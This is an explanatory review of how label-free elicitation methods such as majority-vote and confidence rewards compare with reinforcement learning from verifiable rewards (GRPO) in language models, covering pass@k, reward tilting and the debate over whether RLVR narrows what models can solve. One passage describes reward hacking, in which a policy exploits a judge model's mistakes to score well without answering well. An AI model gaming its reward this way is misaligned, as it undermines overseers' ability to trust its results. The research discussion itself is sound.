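# Label-free elicitation compared with reward-driven reinforcement learning in language models

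## What is being compared, and what it would mean to match

Label-free elicitation methods get a language model to show abilities it already has, using questions but no correct answers, human judgements or reference solutions. Researchers usually compare them with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. RLVR has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but somebody has to supply the answers or write the tests. In fields where models approach expert level, there may be nobody who can do that reliably. One explanation for these gains is that the model had already learned most of the ability from its training text, and the reward merely drew it out. If that is right, label-free methods might do about as well.

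### How a reward changes a model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, by training it on an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or more questions in the same style, because both are plausible continuations. The software picks each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different responses. We can therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over whole responses, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy.

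Suppose a base model gives only three answers to a mathematics problem. A is correct and has probability 0.30. B and C are wrong and have probabilities 0.50 and 0.20. In some sense the model contains the right answer, but on a single try it fails 70% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the two standard ways to change a policy. Supervised fine-tuning takes example responses written by people or another model and adjusts the weights to make each token in them more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no examples because the model writes its own responses. A reward function gives each one a numerical score, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well.

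The usual algorithm for RLVR is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used it to train a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero straight from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. One step goes like this:

1. Take a question and sample a group of responses from the current policy. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question, for 32 questions at a time.
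2. Score each response. DeepSeek's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer (for code, for passing a set of tests) and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage: A = (r − mean) / std.
4. Change the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

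On the three-answer problem, a typical group of 16 holds five A's, eight B's and three C's. If we use an answer key and ignore the format reward, each A scores 1 and every other response scores 0. The mean is about 0.31 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each A gets an advantage of +1.48 and each B or C gets −0.67. With enough repetition, A becomes more common than B. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely relative to the other responses to the same prompt. If all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is therefore zero and the group doesn't push the model toward or away from any answer.

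DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. Average single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer among several samples.

This procedure uses the answer key only in the second step. Any other way of assigning each response a number could replace it without changing the later arithmetic.

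### Where the information about correctness comes from

RLVR in the strict sense uses an external verifier, such as an answer key, a suite of tests, or a proof checker like Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding one, and in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) see exploiting this asymmetry as the more promising route to training without human labels. They classify rewards from compilers and proof checkers as "unsupervised", along with rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. The term is fair for both, since no person labels the individual problems, but Lean's verdict on a given proof doesn't depend on the model's confidence, while a vote among the model's own samples does.

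Tests are weaker evidence than proofs, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete suite. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger generating models produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often.

A method can also drop the verifier but keep the reference answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for subjects such as law and chemistry, where a simple rule cannot easily tell whether two differently worded answers agree. In its method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning, the software replaces the model's final answer with the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer given that reasoning. When only one string counts as correct, the expected reward equals what a checker would give, with less noise. VeriFree raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open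 base model from Alibaba, from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Training with a separate verifier model reached 65.9%. VeriFree's training set had about 61,000 questions, each with a reference answer, so the method is not label-free and its results are not evidence about what a model can do without answers.

The separate verifier in that comparison was itself a small language model, which decided whether an answer agreed with the reference. Using such a judge brings the second model's knowledge and mistakes into training. The policy being trained can learn to exploit those mistakes and score well without answering well, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use neural judges on reasoning tasks. It used them for helpfulness and safety in the later DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training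 stage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding judges that share a blind spot can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

The remaining methods use only prompts. Some just change how to sample from the base model. Internal coherence maximization searches for a set of labels that fit together. Others keep the GRPO loop and compute the reward from the model's confidence or from agreement among its samples. The majority-vote reward, for example, gives 1 to responses that end in the group's most common answer and 0 to all others. In the group of 16 above, the eight B's now each get an advantage of +1, while the five correct A's get −1, the same as the C's. The loop pushes the policy toward the answer it already favoured, an effect researchers call sharpening, even though that answer is wrong here.

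People still have a fair amount to decide when a method uses "nothing but prompts". Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that such methods need well-formed questions, which are also laborious to curate. They reduced the input to a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems, and had the model both propose and solve the questions. People still chose the topic and worded the prompt. For programming, the model that proposed each problem also wrote five unit tests for it. A computer runs those tests, but the expected outputs come from the same kind of model as the solution, so running them provides less outside information than it seems to.

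The answer format is another input, because voting needs a rule for extracting final answers and deciding when two of them agree. This is easy with a boxed number, but He and colleagues note that many general tasks offer no suitable rule, and two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. Format can also account for much of a gain. On linear equations, the self-questioning method of Chen and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, from 44% to 60%, while a baseline that rewarded format instead of agreement reached 55%.

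In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own confidence and found that the number of samples per prompt and the sampling temperature affect how soon training goes wrong. Somebody has to choose these settings and decide when to stop. A researcher who uses scores on a labelled test to find the best stopping point has used labels. The starting model in most of these experiments also carried outside information. It was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples to pass on the abilities of DeepSeek-R1, whose own training relied on verifiers.

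### Having the right answer and picking it out

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single problem with independent samples, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the single-try accuracy. On the three-answer problem, pass@16 is 1 − 0.7^16, or about 0.997. This is also the chance that a GRPO group of 16 contains at least one A, so RLVR with an answer key nearly always has a correct response to reward on this problem.

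In practice nobody knows p exactly, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct sample. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

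Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that a benchmark's average pass@k is lower than its average accuracy would suggest whenever problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.60 and another with probability 0. Its average accuracy is 0.30, the same as on the three-answer problem, but its average pass@16 is 0.50, and drawing more samples would not raise it further.

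Maj@k is accuracy when the most common answer among k samples counts as the model's answer. The procedure goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). On the three-answer problem, with ties broken at random, maj@16 is about 0.17, already worse than a single try, and maj@64 is below 0.04. A large vote picks B because B is more likely than the correct answer, A. If the other 0.70 were spread over ten wrong answers at 0.07 each, a large vote would pick A despite its low probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also draws this contrast.

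Bay and Yearick use the term "identifiability gap" for the difference between producing a right answer and selecting it, and this gap can be very wide on real benchmarks. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports results on competition mathematics for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. When the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from selecting answers by voting or with learned reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

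In code experiments from 2021, a fine-tuned model solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, using unit tests to choose among them raised this to 77.5%. Choosing the sample with the highest average token log-probability, a label-free method that needs no tests, raised it to 44.5%. The label-free gain was about 7 percentage points, compared with about 40 using tests.

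The claim that an ability is present in the base model therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that it can be found there without labels. High pass@k is only partial evidence that the ability is present, since random guessing among three answers also reaches a pass@16 of about 0.998. It doesn't show that the ability can be found without labels, because computing pass@k requires knowing which samples are correct.

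### What "match" can mean

When researchers report that a label-free method matches supervised or reward-driven training, the claim can have three meanings.

A claimed match may concern the labels a method produces for a dataset. Researchers train one copy of a model on those labels and another on the golden labels, the correct answers supplied with the dataset. If the two copies are equally accurate, the method's labels were as good to train on as the golden ones. Neither copy is necessarily trained with reinforcement learning, so this result does not by itself show how the method compares with RLVR.

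Matching may also mean equal single-try accuracy at one point in training. By that measure, the label-free method did better in the code experiments of Jin and colleagues. A model rewarded for low token entropy, meaning confidence at each token, peaked at 16.6% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, while one trained using GRPO with real test cases scored 15.4% after 100.

The most demanding claim by far is that results remain equal as training continues. In the same experiments, GRPO improved steadily, while results with all four confidence rewards levelled off or declined, one falling to 9.3% by step 200. He et al. saw a similar divergence in mathematics when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a majority-vote reward. At first this matched or beat training on the true answers, but it later fell behind. Even with the most stable settings they found, the decline came at around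 1,000 steps.

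## How rewards reshape the probabilities of a model's responses

When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, in the ideal result each response's new probability is its old probability times a factor that depends only on its reward. This formula applies whether the reward comes from an answer key or from a vote among the model's own samples, so we can use it to compare the two on the same problem.

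### The best policy under a drift penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving response y, π(y) the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) the reward. Leaving aside GRPO's clipping and its rescaling of rewards, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible responses. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as they move apart. The positive number β sets the price of drifting.

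To find the best policy, define a new distribution:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Z is only there to make the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this definition for r(y) and substitute the result into J, we get

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₁(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The second is β times another KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π = π₁. So π₁ is the unique optimum. Researchers often call it an exponential tilt of the reference model.

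Only differences in reward affect the probabilities. If one response scores 1 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of exp(1/β), so the effect is larger when β is smaller. A response with probability zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

Real training only approximates this formula, which assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses and that training continues until no further improvement is possible. Some training runs set β to zero, and then the formula no longer determines a single optimal policy, because any mixture of correct responses earns full reward.

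### Three rewards for one problem

In the three-answer problem from the previous section, A is correct but the base model favours B. With β = 1, a true reward of 1 for A and 0 for the others multiplies A's probability of 0.30 by e (about 2.72), giving 0.82. Dividing by the new total of 1.52 gives A a new probability of 0.54. A majority-vote reward, with enough samples for B to win the vote, multiplies B's probability by e instead. The last column of the table shows the result of squaring each probability and rescaling so that they sum to 1.

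| Answer | Base model | True reward | Majority-vote reward | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Halving β to 0.5 widens the gap. A's probability rises to 0.76 with the true reward and falls to 0.07 with the majority vote. These figures apply when the vote's winner stays fixed. Real training repeats the vote after each update. A convergence theorem, discussed later with the collapse of self-generated rewards, covers this case.

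Squaring the base model's probabilities is also a tilt, and a special case of the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power α > 1 and then rescales. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives this distribution from the formula above by using a response's log-probability as its reward. The factor exp(log π₀(y)/β) equals π₀(y) raised to the power 1/β, so the result before rescaling is π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is squaring when β = 1.

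All three changes are distribution shaping, because they reweight responses that the base model can already produce. Only the majority vote and squaring are sharpening, which adds probability to the responses that were already most likely. The true reward moved probability from the model's most likely answer to a less likely one, A, which required somebody to know that A was correct. Evidence that RLVR only reweights what the base model could already do is therefore evidence of shaping, but it does not by itself show that the labels were unnecessary.

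If B, the model's most common answer, had been correct, the majority-vote reward and the true reward would have been identical, and so would their optimal policies. How well voting can replace an answer key on a dataset therefore depends heavily on how often the most common answer is correct. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained the same models toward both kinds of target, a comparison discussed in a later section.

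Voting and squaring can also favor different answers. The table treats each answer as one response, but a model can usually reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning. Suppose one response gives A with probability 0.30, while ten responses give B and four give C, each with probability 0.05. Voting adds up the probabilities of all the responses that give the same answer, so it still picks B, with a total of 0.50. Squaring the probability of each individual response and renormalizing would raise A from 0.30 to 0.72.

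Tomihari and Sato show that as the exponent α increases, average accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the current power distribution. Accuracy therefore rises exactly when this covariance is positive. In the table's version of the problem, the covariance starts at about −0.05, so accuracy falls as soon as α increases. They also tested a network with random weights, whose probabilities carry no information about mathematics. Sampling from its power distribution produced responses with higher log-probability, but accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems stayed at zero.

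### Why sharpening can help without new information

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that sharpening can improve a model without outside information because the gain is computational. They accept that a model cannot gain information about correct answers by processing its own outputs, which follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known efficient method always works. The weights may therefore determine which response is most probable even though ordinary sampling rarely produces it.

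Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model toward responses with a higher "self-reward", a score computed from the model alone. Their theory uses log-probability as the score. The simplest such process is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the most probable response has probability p, about 3/p samples are enough to draw it at least once with 95% confidence, or 3,000 samples for p = 0.001. Fine-tuning the model on the selected responses moves this sampling into training, so that a single sample may be enough later. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1/p across prompts. Sharpening by sampling is therefore impractical when even the most probable response is extremely rare.

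The theory does not guarantee that the most probable response is correct. In the three-answer problem, the most probable response is B, and best-of-16 returns B unless none of the 16 samples is B, which happens about once in 65,000 tries.

Huang and colleagues tested whether more probable responses are more likely to be correct, using seven post-trained models on six tasks. For each question, they drew 50 responses and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat taking one random sample in every case. They also compared it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and approximates sharpening with little compute. Their method was more accurate than greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and task and less accurate in the other 18.

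The largest relative gain, 127% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on college physics, started from a baseline below chance. Greedy decoding had scored 14.7% on the four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%, and the improved score was about 33%. On the competition mathematics dataset MATH, results ranged from a 26% relative gain for Mistral-7B-Instruct to a 7% loss for the Llama model.

Huang and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. Sometimes the model was too weak on a task for its probabilities to be a useful guide. The method also tended to favor short responses, because every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1. On grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 lost 12% of its accuracy relative to greedy decoding because the method selected brief answers that skipped the reasoning.

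Majority voting over the same 50 samples did much better, beating greedy decoding in 40 of the 42 combinations. On MATH, Mistral solved 23% of the problems with greedy decoding, about 29% with selection by log-probability, and about 40% with voting, but 82% of the problems had at least one correct response among the 50.

The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on the models' own highest-probability responses, choosing four model-and-task pairs on which best-of-50 had looked promising. Accuracy rose on all four, by 2% to 19% relative to greedy decoding. However, they reported the best checkpoint from each training run, and choosing a checkpoint by accuracy requires labels.

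### What training can reach

Because a probability of zero stays at zero, RLVR can never leave the base model's support, meaning the set of responses with nonzero probability. For language models, this limit excludes almost nothing, because the network's final step turns raw scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never returns exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite response the generation rules allow therefore has some probability. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, gives a nonzero probability to a correct solution of any problem, as long as the solution fits in its output. Probabilities of exactly zero appear only when the software adds a rule, such as discarding the least likely tokens at each step.

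A more useful question is what a model can solve within a limited number of samples. Wu and colleagues let s be the chance that one sampled response to a question passes the verifier. They call a question accessible at a threshold ε if s exceeds ε. Since nobody can observe s directly, they draw n samples and count the question as within the model's "empirical support" if at least one passes. The chance that at least one passes is the question's pass@n.

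A question that fails this test may still be solvable. After 8,192 samples with no success, we can say with 95% confidence only that s is below about 1 in 2,700. The limit is much tighter during GRPO training. With 16 samples per group and s at 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a correct response to reward.

To see what RLVR changes, Wu and colleagues tested models from before and after training on the same questions. One of the trained models was Nvidia's ProRL-1.5B-v2, which started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned for reasoning. Out of 3,404 questions, both models produced correct responses to 2,388 and neither did to 793. The trained model solved 48 that the earlier one did not, and failed to solve 175 that the earlier one did. Some of these differences are due to chance, because two runs of the same model would also differ on questions it rarely solves.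 But chance alone would not produce more than three times as many losses as gains.

How many gains count as new abilities depends on how many attempts the starting model gets at each problem. One task was to colour a graph of 20 points so that no two connected points shared a colour. The trained model solved 88% of these puzzles with a single attempt at each. The starting model solved 2.3% with eight attempts per puzzle, which makes the ability seem new, but it solved 90% with 4,096 attempts.

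Wu and colleagues suggest that such jumps may come from combining skills the model already has but uses unreliably. This is plausible because improvements on individual steps compound. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 80% of the time completes all of them about 1% of the time. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, it completes them all 82% of the time. They also suggest that the trained model may simply put its answers in the expected format more consistently.

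### One set of weights for all prompts

So far the argument has treated each prompt separately, as if training could change the responses to one question and leave everything else alone. In a real model, every prompt uses the same weights. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, work out what one update does elsewhere. If training on response y to prompt x uses advantage A and a small step size η, then for any other prompt x′ and response y′,

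change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A · K

K measures how similarly the two log-probabilities depend on the weights. Each log-probability has a gradient, the list of rates at which it changes as each weight changes, and K is the dot product of the two gradients. Rewarding y also makes y′ more likely if K is positive, but makes y′ less likely if K is negative.

This weakens any limit derived by considering each prompt separately. A model that never solves a problem during training may still become able to solve it, because it was rewarded for similar reasoning on other problems. Likewise, the table's figures for majority voting assume that the vote on that problem is the only influence, but correct votes on related problems could raise A's probability again.

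Shared weights can also lower pass@k. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a reward of 0 or 1, the ideal tilt never lowers it, because the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor of at least 1, but real training often does. In the mathematics experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, single-try accuracy kept rising, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below the base model's and kept falling. Over the same period, training lowered the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written for other problems. The size of this effect correlated strongly with the fall in pass@k, although the correlation doesn't rule out other causes.

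Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that average pass@256 can also hide gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8 and the estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can still reduce the model's success on other problems. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. A few of the gains may be due to luck, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

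A second experiment by the same team is harder to explain that way. They updated the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong. Standard GRPO gets no learning signal from such a group, so they used a reward of −1 for wrong answers without subtracting the group's mean. This lowers the probability of the wrong responses the model sampled, which shifts probability to other responses. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then built a training method that focuses on problems with few or no correct samples. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30. On two other hard benchmarks, it only avoided the usual losses. The method still needs a verifier to identify the problems the model keeps getting wrong.

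The mix of gains and losses may depend on what the model learned before RLVR. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, first tested this on a small image classifier. They pretrained it on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied GRPO. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but pass@k later fell as the network forgot the common ones. This decline did not occur in a network that started from random weights.

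They then found that RLVR had changed the internal features of language models very little. A linear approximation around the base model's weights often predicted the trained model's behaviour well. This supports the view that RLVR mostly reuses what pretraining supplied. But the approximation still requires a direction in which to move the weights, and in these experiments that direction came from rewards based on correct answers.

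## Repeated sampling as a test of what the base model can already do

If a model can already solve a problem, it should produce a correct response when sampled often enough. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used this idea to test RLVR. When they drew many samples per problem, the base models solved more problems than the RLVR-trained models. They concluded that RLVR adds no new reasoning and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Researchers still disputed that conclusion in October 2026.

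### How the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models, Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, with RLVR versions that other groups had released. Most of the RLVR versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which ran GRPO on school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to the 2024 AIME. The largest k was 128 on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per response. The team also tested programming and image-based mathematics, where the starting models were already post-trained.

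In all three areas, the trained model led at k = 1, but the base model's pass@k rose faster and overtook it within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two stronger RLVR models began nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME but fell behind as k increased.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

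| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single-try accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. When the team compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, using the 150-step model for GRPO, models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model on pass@256. The loss may therefore come as much from training for too long as from reinforcement learning itself.

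Training can also raise the whole curve. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a procedure called distillation, and the resulting model stayed well above its base model at every k. Distillation gives the model solutions written by a stronger model, whereas RLVR only scores what the model writes itself.

To see whether the trained models solved any new problems, the team listed the problems each model had solved at least once. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

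They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity was about the same for the trained model's responses as for the more typical of its own. This is weak evidence that the base model would have written those responses, because two problems are very few and an average can hide an unlikely step that the solution depends on. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would take that step only about once in 10,000 tries.

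The conclusion that RLVR narrows a model needs four things to be true:

- A correct answer among k samples shows that the model can solve the problem and did not just guess.
- The results would be similar with longer training or a different training objective.
- The crossing reflects a difference between the models, not sampling noise or the test settings.
- When the trained model misses a problem k times, it has lost the ability to solve it.

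### Lucky answers

Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Someone guessing uniformly at random 1,024 times would get a given problem right at least once with probability 1 − (999/1000)^1024, or about 64%, and so would "solve" about 19 of 30 problems by chance. A language model's mistakes are not uniform guesses, so the number it solves by chance could be higher or lower, but pass@1024 on this test needs a check on the reasoning.

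Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and removed the problems that the base model occasionally got right when asked to answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The curves looked much the same on those 18. They then read every response with a correct answer to the hardest remaining problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. The trained model had at least one valid solution for four out of six. The same check on grade-school problems gave 24 out of 25 for the base model and 23 out of 25 for the trained one. So some rare successes are real solutions, although a difference of one or two AIME problems is too small to show which model has more of them.

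Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied with a stricter measure called CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". It counts a response as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct, and otherwise uses the same formula as pass@k. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each piece of reasoning several times. The researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

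They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it with a variant of GRPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their answers. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model found valid solutions within a few tries. It had no advantage on Minerva.

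Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward that depends only on the answer could improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's responses reason correctly and 90% of those reach the right answer, while flawed reasoning reaches it 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation about 0.49. In a large group, GRPO gives valid reasoning an average advantage of +1.00 and flawed reasoning an average of −0.43. The average is positive for valid reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning whenever valid reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. The researchers accept that this condition can fail, in which case training reinforces the flawed reasoning. In their training run, accuracy on the easier training questions approached 100%, but a substantial share of the correct answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

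The reply weakens the claim of narrowing, at least for this model on the AIME, because much of the base model's catch-up at large sample counts came from correct answers without valid reasoning. But the reply does not show that the valid reasoning was new. The argument about advantages concerns valid responses that the model already samples, so it also describes reweighting.

The judge is another weak point. If a problem has 50 lucky answers among 1,024 samples and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of such answers, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 39%. Judging each answer several times reduces this risk, but stricter rules for accepting an answer also reject more valid solutions.

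Programming problems don't need a judge to rule out lucky guesses, because a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found that the base model also overtook the RL-trained model on these problems when given enough samples, so lucky guesses can't fully explain the result.

### Longer training and other objectives

A team at Nvidia argued in 2025 that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the model had explored enough. Its ProRL models started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The team trained them for much longer, on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and made three changes to GRPO to keep training from stalling:

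- Separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability, so that unlikely tokens have more room to grow.
- Dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong.
- Periodic resets, which replace the reference model in the drift penalty with the current policy.

The resets matter most for the question of limits because they can make a very rare solution common. In the ideal case from the previous section, one round of training multiplies the odds of a correct response against a wrong one by exp(1/β), and n rounds with a reset between them multiply those odds by exp(n/β).

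*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report on the same recipe and starting model, lists gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science and technical subjects, and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are large for such a small model, but they don't show how the starting and trained models compare after thousands of samples.

Wu and colleagues made that comparison, with up to 16,384 samples per problem on some puzzles. The first ProRL model solved 36 problems that the starting model did not, and missed 163 that the starting model had solved. The second version's totals, given in the previous section, were similar, and only nine of the 48 problems it newly solved were in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, with 8,192 samples per problem, the starting model solved 28 of 30 problems and the first ProRL model solved 25. On leg-counting puzzles, ProRL solved 28% on the first try, compared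 with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 tries ProRL reached 30% and the starting model 40%.

On three other types of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of samples tried. This gives some support to the claim that long training extends the range of problems a model can solve, but only for some of the puzzles tested.

When Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. The number of problems that the starting model solved but the trained model did not grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300.

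Changing the objective may help more than training for longer. GRPO rewards every correct response, even on problems the model usually solves. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, trained for pass@K directly. In their method, a response's advantage is the difference in expected best score between random sets of K responses that include it and sets that leave it out. With K = 4 and a group of 16 responses, a lone correct response gets an advantage of 1. If ten are correct, each gets about 0.01. The corresponding GRPO values are about 3.9 and 0.8, so GRPO favours rare successes much less strongly.

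On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the new method's average pass@256 across five mathematics benchmarks was 5.2% higher than that of an earlier method with the same aim, and also higher than GRPO's. This comparison includes only trained models, so we can't tell from it whether any of them outperformed the base model.

### Which crossings survive

By 2026, both sides of the debate treated the crossing of the two models' pass@k curves as established. Yang (2026) tested it in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. The estimates of pass@k for different k come from the same responses, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead computed the difference in pass@k between the two models on the same problems, with a band that should contain the entire true difference curve 95% of the time. A crossing counts as supported if the band lies entirely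 above zero at one k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

Yang applied this criterion to nine public RLVR models, using 1,000 problems and limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one passed, narrowly, and it no longer did after correcting for multiple tests. Four of the nine were SimpleRL-Zoo models from the study by Yue and colleagues. Their curves all visibly crossed, but the evidence for three of the crossings was too weak to meet the criterion.

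Failing to detect a crossing in a test like this is not good evidence that there is none. Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem had only a 21% chance of detecting ProRL's apparent loss. Adding problems raises this chance much more than drawing more samples per problem.

The token limit matters because a response that runs out of room before giving its answer counts as wrong. Models from before RLVR often ramble, so short limits tend to hurt them more. Yang tested one RLVR model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, and its starting model on the same problems with three limits:

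| Token limit | Starting model cut off | Trained model cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | supported |

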